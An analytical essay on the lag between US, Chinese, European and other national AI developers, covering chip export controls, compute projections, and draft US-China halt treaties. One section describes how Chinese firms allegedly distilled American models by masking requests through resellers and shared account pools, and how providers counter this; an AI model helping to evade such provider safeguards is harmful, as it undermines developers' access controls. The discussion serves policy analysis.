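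Beijing was also keeping H200s out, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so 600,000 of them would provide about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. The 600,000 figure is somewhat uncertain. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of these chips, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little, so Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not at all.

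If the number is even roughly right, Chinese developers are short of compute partly because of their own government's policy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, noticed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 and thinks China's own chips are many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing seems to be accepting slower progress now so that foreign governments have less power over its industry later. A government that thought AGI was a year or two away would probably make the opposite choice. If Beijing changed its mind, it could release whatever is in Hong Kong within weeks.

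### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also pointed to Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

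American export law did little to prevent this until 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share workloads, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one job between them. The rule covers chips already installed abroad. Operators that were serving Chinese customers before it took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

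The limit equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the 4 × 10^24 FLOP training of DeepSeek's R1, and more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A company that stayed under the limit could therefore use foreign chips to fine-tune models and run experiments, but not to train a new flagship model.

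How well the rule works will depend on licensing, enforcement and perhaps the courts. The department will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court. Earlier controls have also had gaps. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which nobody may export to China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

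Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported the first effects in an article carried by The Business Times. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One source said the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule cannot be the main reason for missing a November release, since it took effect only on the 19th. The source attributed part of the existing delay to better American safeguards against distillation.

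Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all foreign access, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Slower releases would increase its lag even if every new model were as competitive at launch as the last. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on launch day. A company that always launches five months behind is 11 months behind just before its next launch if it releases every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases every 12 months.

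Moonshot may not lose all access. It is looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Triolo puts Alibaba alongside Moonshot among the leading Chinese developers that depend more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make China's industry harder to cut off later.

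### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Transcripts of the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The technique is common and often legitimate, for instance when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller, cheaper one.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.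 They allegedly hid the source of their requests by using grey-market resellers and shared pools of premium accounts. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as a training cost, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

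Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the claims were "still contested allegations". The accusers have an interest, since American companies want to protect their products and the agencies want to protect the American lead.

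The best evidence against the denials comes from the Chinese side. The people who told Reuters about Moonshot's and Z.ai's delays said stronger safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which would make little sense if neither was distilling. One of them said Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. These sources are anonymous, and none of this shows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. Moonshot may well have both improved its architecture and distilled American models.

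Distillation also seems better suited to refining a model than to building one. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of distilled tokens would be a small addition, although their quality may make them much more valuable than ordinary text. Chan similarly thinks safeguards against distillation will mostly affect post-training, which improves an existing model for particular tasks, while the limits on rented compute will affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

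A company that relies on distillation also has to wait for a stronger model to become available, and that model's owner can make distillation less effective. The agencies advise American companies to vary their answers, limit the reasoning they reveal, and send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. These safeguards do little good if distillers can switch to another company's model that is nearly as strong, as Moonshot reportedly did when it turned to Google and Meta. But distillation would not help anyone reproduce the first AGI if its developer kept it for its own staff, because distillers would have no answers to copy.

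### Stolen and published weights

Stealing a frontier model could eliminate a developer's lag immediately. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. About 21 of Huawei's newest chips would have enough memory to hold one copy. Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even states with no serious AI industry could run a stolen model.

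But stolen weights go out of date. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model stolen on the day it sets a record will be seven points behind six months later. The thief would lack the training data, the code and the people who know how to improve the model, and would still need a lot of compute to train a successor. These limits would matter less if the stolen model were good at AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model early in 2027, partly for this reason. The thieves would still be at a disadvantage, because they could run fewer copies than the company could.

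A developer can take the same shortcut legally by starting from a model with open weights, which lets it skip the expensive pretraining run. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 suggests how far a company can get without a new pretraining run. Z.ai built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and by the company's own assessment it performs as well as models three or four times that size.

In late November 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer in a third country that starts from Chinese weights therefore begins about as far behind the United States as China is. The developer also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and Alibaba has not released those of its larger Qwen 4 model. Chinese developers can also build on each other's models, which helps the weaker ones catch up but does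 little for the strongest.

### Adding a lag to GPT-6 Astra

The simplest projection adds one of Epoch's three lags to the release date of GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026. With a lag of four months, Epoch's more generous estimate for open-weight models in early 2026, a Chinese model would match Astra in January 2027. With the average lag for Chinese models since 2023, seven months, that would happen in April 2027, and with the longest lag in that period, 14 months, in November 2027.

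We can test this kind of projection on older models. Ten American models each set a new record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and February 2026. For each, the table shows how long Chinese developers took to release a model with a best-estimate score at least as high.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
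| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

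The average lag is 6.5 months. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the table leaves out record-setting models that no Chinese model had matched by 1 September, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then almost six months old. The 14-month lag dates from when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4, and no lag in the table is close to it. If Astra follows the pattern of the ten models in the table, a Chinese model will match it between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, most likely around March or April.

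The later part of that range looks more plausible. Moonshot made the most recent Chinese model to set a national record in Epoch's data, and its next flagship may not arrive until the middle of 2027. Z.ai's next flagship could also arrive after the first quarter, so a match in January would probably have to come from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The method also assumes that Astra was an ordinary step forward. If a release is much better than the one before it, other developers will need longer to catch up, and an average based on ordinary releases will give a date that is too early. A Chinese model that matched Astra's overall score could still be much worse at particular tasks, such as hacking, where Chinese models have done badly. It would also be behind the frontier if American companies had released something better in the meantime.

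### If the two sides improve at different speeds

A lag stays constant only if both sides improve equally fast. The leader might start to improve faster if AI systems begin to do much of AI research, because it would have the best systems and the most chips to run them on.

Suppose that the leader is 8 index points ahead, as closed models were on average in early 2026, and that both sides have been gaining 14 points a year. If AI assistance then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year while the follower stays at 14, the gap grows to 22 points after a year. The lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and by that measure it would grow only from about seven months to about nine. But at 14 points a year, the follower would need almost 19 months to reach the level the leader had attained by then.

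The follower might speed up as well. If it reached the ability level at which the leader had accelerated, and could then use its own models in the same way, its pace would double about seven months after the leader's did. The gap would then stop growing at 16 points. At the doubled pace, the follower would cover 16 points in just under seven months, so the lag would return to its old length.

There is a precedent for this. Progress at the frontier sped up after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, and Chinese developers have since improved almost as fast as American ones. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year.

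An acceleration from AI research assistants might be harder to copy. DeepSeek needed a method and a moderate amount of compute to build a reasoning model, but a company that wants thousands of AI researchers needs enough chips to run thousands of copies and their experiments. China's chip shortage would then limit the speed of its research as well as the size of its training runs. However, the frontier on Epoch's index has followed a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of the doubling in data up to 1 September 2026.

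The next table compares several possibilities, all starting from an 8-point gap.

| Leader's pace (points a year) | Follower's pace (points a year) | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 28 | 14 | 22 |
| 28 | 14 for seven months, then 28 | 16 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 |
| 0 | 14 | Follower leads by 6 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 |

The starting point is uncertain too. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best American model was almost 11 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Less than three months later, on the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, the gap was about 5 points.

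The fourth row describes a slowdown at the frontier, which could happen if American companies ran into technical limits that their followers had not yet reached. The last two rows describe an American pause. A follower that kept improving at its previous rate would catch up in about seven months. If it improved only half as fast once it had nobody to copy, it would need 14 months. Past data cannot show which is more likely, because American developers have never paused long enough to test it.

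More efficient algorithms also help a developer that is behind. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer with 1/25 of the leader's compute can reach the leader's current level in about three years. The largest runs of 2025 used about 25 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, yet Chinese developers have usually matched new American models in about half a year. Their later models presumably used more compute than R1, but the developers probably also saved a lot of compute by copying methods that others had shown to work. General algorithmic progress does not close the gap by itself, since the leader can use the same improvements on far more chips. But it does mean that limiting China's chips can delay a Chinese AGI without ruling it out.

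### Published forecasts

Most well-known forecasts of AGI are about when the first one will appear anywhere. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus's question about the first general AI system doesn't distinguish between countries. To get a Chinese date from such a forecast, we have to add the forward-looking lag, which a burst of AI-assisted research could make much longer than seven months. The date of the first AGI is uncertain by years, so for now that uncertainty affects the Chinese date much more than the lag does. The lag would become more important once an American company was close to building AGI.

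*AI 2027* is more specific about China, describing how an American and a Chinese developer might compete. But it is a scenario, so it does not give the probability that a Chinese company reaches AGI by a certain year. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* criticises the compute forecast published with *AI 2027* for almost completely ignoring Chinese chip production. Epoch's later estimates suggest that this omission made little difference to the world total, because Huawei makes such a small share. It matters more for a forecast of what China could do if it lost access to foreign chips.

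Forecasts about particular models or components are easier to check. March 2027, scaling01's date for a Chinese model to match Claude Mythos Preview, is close to the average date projected for matching the newer Astra, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong. On hardware alone, Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by 2027. Chinese models have so far trailed American ones by about half a year despite a chip lag of four years, partly because Chinese developers could buy, rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips and learn from American models. If the controls of late 2026 hold, the flagship models due in 2027 will be the first real test of how well Chinese developers do without that help.

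## Assessing Europe and the other states that might build AGI

In October 2026, the best model from outside the United States and China came from Mistral AI, a French company. At least five Chinese models that anyone could download were stronger. France is one of the middle powers, the states that have money, talent or a place in the chip supply chain but no frontier developer. These states are unlikely to overtake American and Chinese companies that keep improving their models. But if the United States and China agreed to stop, other states could continue, so anyone drafting an agreement needs to know how long each of them would then take to train a frontier model.

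### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of its flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October and the full version a month later. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, uses 52 billion of them at a time, and costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. The preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, scored 46, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, had a score of 58 in late September.

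Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model then almost three months old, scored 44 on the same index, six points above Mistral's Large 4. Public American models had passed Kimi K3's level on Epoch's index by early March, so Large 4 was at least seven months behind the United States, and probably more, given its lower score. This estimate is crude because it combines two indices, and Mistral had not finished training the version that Artificial Analysis tested.

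The model was also expensive for what it did. Each task on the index cost $1.13 at Mistral's list price at launch, compared with $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is about the same size.

Mistral's best result was in hacking. Large 4 scored 82% on a test that requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral calls this the highest score of any model, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% only because they declined the tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79% and beat Large 4 on both of the other tests in the same cyber index.

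Mistral treats the lack of refusals as a selling point, since defenders also need to show that a flaw exists before they can fix it. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral vice-president Pierre Stock says that publishing the weights guarantees that nobody can cut customers off. For the same reason, no later agreement could withdraw the model. Compressed versions run on four to eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a small company could afford.

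### Mistral's money and chips

Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation above €21 billion, the largest equity round by any European technology company. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion, about 40 times Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the money would give the company an amount of compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". His prediction could prove true of the smaller Chinese companies, which are short of chips themselves.

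Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. The company has also announced a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris, with 18,000 of these chips, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure*, although customers will use many of them.

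Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*. One site, in a disused Swedish paper mill, will provide 23 megawatts and cost Mistral and its partner €1.2 billion. Epoch AI put the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in the world, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If Mistral meets its 2027 target, it will have about a fifth of that capacity, spread over several sites.

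### Gigafactories and a "CERN for AI"

The European Union wants to subsidise up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies and researchers could rent. The most powerful public AI facility in Europe has about 25,000 advanced processors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four of the planned sites would have at least 75,000 processors each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000 if all seven are built.

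Construction had not begun by early December. The EU had moved the deadline for bids from November to February 2027 for the smaller sites and to 30 December for the larger ones, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, hoped projects could start within a year. Operators then have up to 18 months to open, so the first sites might not run until 2029, and those would be smaller versions. The four medium sites can start with 25,000 processors each, according to Agence Europe.

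The money for expansion is uncertain too. Only about €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed on. Private investors are meant to pay about two thirds of the €30 billion total, but Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that they are losing interest because very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The EU wants computing power split evenly between training and running models, while industry experts put current demand at 30% training and 70% running.

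In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, the prize was up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year. That amount of computing power is much better suited to building a model for European public services than to trying to build a frontier model.

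The more ambitious programme goes back to February 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she wanted to repeat the success of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, promised €800 million over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering support. The seven governments plan to add 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computers, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026).

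A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running without a break. If they are as fast as H100s and run at 40% of their maximum speed, they will perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. Even if EFAI used its entire annual allowance on one training run, that run would use less than a third as much compute as SpaceXAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

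But EFAI is interested in models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, and doesn't plan to build a bigger chatbot. A laboratory like this could matter far more than its compute suggests if large language models don't lead to AGI, but EFAI will do little to bring Europe closer if they do. It had no director in early December, and its founders don't expect to start operations until the second quarter of 2027.

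The next table compares these plans with Colossus 2. Where the sources give only a number of chips, the power figure is an estimate based on an assumed two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Project | Status, early December 2026 | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (United States) | Operating | Several hundred thousand | 946 MW |
| Cluster for Mistral Large 4 | Operating | 3,800 | About 8 MW |
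| Mistral's Essonne site | Announced at full size | 18,000 | About 36 MW |
| All of Mistral's European sites | Planned for end of 2027 | Not announced | 200 MW |
| EFAI's share of public computers | Planned from 2027 | 11,400 | About 23 MW |
| Seven EU gigafactories at full size | Taking bids | 600,000 | About 1,200 MW |

At full size, the seven gigafactories together would be only about a quarter larger than one American data centre was in September 2026. American companies would supply their chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

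### How long Europe would need

Suppose the United States and China stop all new frontier training, but chips already sold abroad keep working and published weights stay online. A European developer then tries to match GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train Astra, so assume 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Astra came out more than a year after Grok 4 and may have taken more compute, which would make the training runs below longer.

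A Grace Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the cluster behind Large 4 performs 3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run would take 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or just over four years. If Mistral took all 18,000 chips planned for Essonne away from its customers, they could finish the run in about ten and a half months.

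Better algorithms would shorten the run. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold in a year, as it has in the past, a developer who started a year later could finish in three and a half months. But much of that progress came from the companies that would have stopped.

Besides getting enough compute, Mistral would have to manage a run several times larger than any it is known to have completed, and its models were already at least seven months behind the leaders'. If it improved half as fast as the frontier once did, because it had nobody left to copy, it would need at least 14 months to reach the leaders' last models. Allowing for failed runs and construction delays, a year and a half to three years seems a reasonable estimate for catching up. Scher and colleagues' guess of perhaps a couple of years falls within that range.

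A halt would leave thousands of American and Chinese specialists unable to do their usual work. Some would presumably move to Paris, which could speed up European AI development. Mistral could also start from the best Chinese open-weight models, though it would still be as far behind the United States as China is.

The United States could also slow a European AGI project by refusing to sell Europe more chips. That would hurt the gigafactories badly but would not stop a project that already had 18,000 chips.

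### Britain and Google DeepMind

Britain has some of the best AI researchers in the world, and many of them work for an American company. Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. The combined group, Google DeepMind, is still based in London but belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Parliament could make it illegal for anyone in Britain, including Google DeepMind's London staff, to train or help train certain models. Ministers could also restrict what data centres in Britain do, or extend export controls to model weights. Since January 2022 they have had the power to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but Google had already bought DeepMind by then.

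Britain could not make Alphabet hand over Gemini, its flagship model, if the weights sit on servers in the United States, and it could not stop Alphabet from moving the work to California. If Britain joined an agreement and the United States did not, the main effect might be that some researchers emigrated. If the United States joined and Britain did not, American law would still bind Alphabet, which would be unlikely to let its London office continue a project that could get the company prosecuted at home.

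The remaining risk is that DeepMind's researchers leave. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has already left to found a company in London. If an American halt led dozens of his former colleagues to do the same, Britain, unlike France, would have a team that had already built frontier models.

That team would be short of chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful public AI computer in Britain when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. On the assumptions above, it would need more than seven years to match Astra. A British project with private data centres or newly bought chips might take two to three years. Without the Google DeepMind staff, though, it would probably take longer than a French one.

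### The Gulf, East Asia, India and Russia

Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 above every other model it had tested from outside the United States and China, so the remaining states start further behind. The times in this table are rough judgements based on the same test. They depend most on whether a state has people who have trained a large model, since chips are easier to buy.

| State | Example of a home-grown model | Compute in use or bought | Compute announced or authorised | Time to match Astra alone |
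|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 519 billion parameters (early 2026) | About 13,000 chips bought by the government in 2025 | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips (October 2025) | 2 to 3 years |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, 32 billion parameters (September 2025) | No full public count | 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or equivalent (November 2025); 5 GW campus | 2 to 4 years |
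| Japan | NTT's tsuzumi 2, 30 billion parameters (October 2025) | 6,128 H200s in the public ABCI 3.0; over 10,000 chips at SoftBank (2025) | About ¥1 trillion of state support over five years (late 2025) | 2 to 4 years |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM, 34 billion parameters (August 2025) | No full public count | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (November 2025); 1.9 GW by 2030 | 3 to 5 years |
| India | Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model (February 2026) | About 38,000 chips of various kinds in a national pool | Further additions to the pool | 3 to 5 years |
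| Russia | Sber's GigaChat Ultra, 702 billion parameters (November 2025) | No full public count | No comparable public order | More than 5 years |

**United Arab Emirates.** The Emirates could soon have more than enough chips for an Astra-sized training run. If G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government, received all 35,000 chips that Washington authorised in November 2025, it could complete one in five and a half months. But American companies will operate much of the country's planned five-gigawatt campus, and Washington attached security conditions to the chips. The government could seize the machines, but it would then lose the suppliers' support and any hope of buying more. Local researchers also have little experience training models this large. They built K2 Think by adapting Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model from Alibaba. The country says it aims to be a global centre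 for AI, which it can achieve largely by hosting other people's models.

**Saudi Arabia.** Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, received the same authorisation as G42 and wants to become the world's third-largest provider of AI computing and services, after the United States and China. Its ALLaM model specialises in Arabic and is tiny by the standards of late 2026. Saudi Arabia has a smaller research base than the Emirates, so it would depend even more on hiring foreigners.

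**South Korea.** Several Korean companies have trained large models from scratch in a government competition. If the 13,000 chips the government bought in 2025 were all as fast as a Grace Blackwell, they would take about 15 months to match Astra. The government's planned share of the Nvidia order, 50,000 chips, would take less than four months. Yet Seoul's frontier project, planned to start in 2027, targets only the leading Chinese open models. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory but depends on American companies for the processors.

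**Japan.** Japanese companies have mostly built small models for business. NTT designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single chip so customers can keep their data in-house. The government wants a much larger domestic model, partly to control robots, a sensible goal for a country with strong manufacturers and a shrinking workforce. Japan has money and engineers, but its ABCI 3.0 supercomputer would take more than six years to do an Astra-sized training run, so it would have to buy Nvidia chips first.

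**India.** India's national pool of chips is less useful than its size suggests, because the government shares it among universities, start-ups and public bodies, and many of the chips are old or designed for other work. Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for its model, which would take almost ten years to match Astra. India's stated priority is cheap AI that works in its own languages. But many Indian engineers have worked on frontier models in California, and India would get closer to the frontier much faster if they returned.

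**Russia.** The United States has banned sales of advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022, so Russian companies rely on older stock, smuggling and whatever China will sell them. President Vladimir Putin describes domestic AI as a matter of national sovereignty. Sber, a state-controlled bank, has trained a large model called GigaChat Ultra, but Russia has no obvious way to get the tens of thousands of modern chips it would need to match Astra. The most plausible ways around this shortage are a stolen model or Huawei chips that China no longer needs for its own training.

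### Whether national programmes are a path to AGI

The best argument that these programmes could lead to AGI is that training a strong model keeps getting cheaper. The cluster that trained Mistral's Large 4 could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in 12 days, and R1 was only about four months behind the American frontier when it came out. Mistral was founded in 2023 and built a trillion-parameter model in three years, with a fraction of what American companies spend.

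Governments also have a reason to keep paying. Washington temporarily banned foreign access to some of Anthropic's models, and any customer of an American company has to consider that this might happen again. Open Chinese models do not fully solve the problem, because Chinese companies may stop publishing them. Mensch argues in Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* that Mistral can promise its customers better models next year only if it trains them itself. French President Emmanuel Macron said "We can win this race" at the Paris summit where EFAI began, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

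Sceptics can reply that cheaper training helps the leaders just as much. The compute that produced a near-frontier model in January 2025 produces an outdated one now, and the frontier will have moved again by the time a programme has spent three years building its data centres. Governments also don't need a frontier model for most of what they say they want, such as good service in their own language, control over data and protection from an American cut-off. A ministry in Seoul or New Delhi can get these by adapting downloaded Chinese weights, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The lack of European customers for training capacity suggests that most companies agree.

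The sceptics are probably right while the leaders keep racing. Mistral is a partial exception because it trains large models from scratch, but even it markets itself more on independence than on having the best models. A halt by the United States and China would weaken the sceptics' argument considerably. The frontier would stop moving, so a three-year project would no longer be out of date when it finished, and a government that had been content to adapt other people's models could hope to own the best one in the world.

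A state that runs an adapted model would already have some of what it needs to train its own. The chips that serve an adapted model to millions of users can often train a new one, and many of the engineers can do both jobs. If South Korea's Nvidia order and the European gigafactories go ahead, South Korea and Europe will have far more of those chips by the end of the decade, and most of the times in the table will get shorter.

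## Choosing the kind of agreement, and whom each kind needs

Whether France or South Korea needs to sign depends on what the agreement is for. A worldwide halt eventually needs every state that could build AGI, while a hotline needs only two governments. Other proposals would slow development, keep a group of allies ahead of China, have states build AGI jointly, or rely on the threat of sabotage. A drafter could combine several of these, as some of their proponents do.

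### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues wrote their November 2025 draft as a deal between the United States and China that other states would join later. It would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Under that rule, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra but could hardly improve it, since 10^23 FLOP is about one five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

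A company planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first report its code, data and expected compute to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The body could then monitor the run and pause it if the results looked alarming. The body could also authorise specialised training, for instance for medicine.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous vote. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and MIRI accepts that this may never change. Each would therefore have a veto over budgets, challenge inspections and lasting changes to the limits, although the technical body's director could tighten a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. In the sister draft, a council of 15 decides most matters by majority. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has a seat, and the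 other ten members are elected. Middle powers would presumably prefer that version, but the United States and China probably would not, because other states could outvote them on how large their training runs may be.

A halt on these terms cannot start unless both the United States and China join. It also needs help from states that have no frontier developer. Most AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. The draft requires members to put chip factories under monitoring or shut them down, so Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate early, though neither would have a vote on the council. Taiwan's role would be especially awkward because Beijing claims the island and objects when Taiwan signs treaties as a state.

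If a smaller state refused to join, members could deny it chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facilities it was using to build superintelligence. If the United States or China left, the halt would probably collapse. A departing member must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. But the council acts only by unanimous vote, so it would struggle to take such action against one of its two founders.

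The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

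One objection is that a short pause could suffice if AI systems did the alignment research themselves, as some companies hope. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs might not be good enough to solve alignment, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Another objection is that a government that tracks chips and interviews researchers could abuse those powers. They admit this but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but much weaker if it is decades away.

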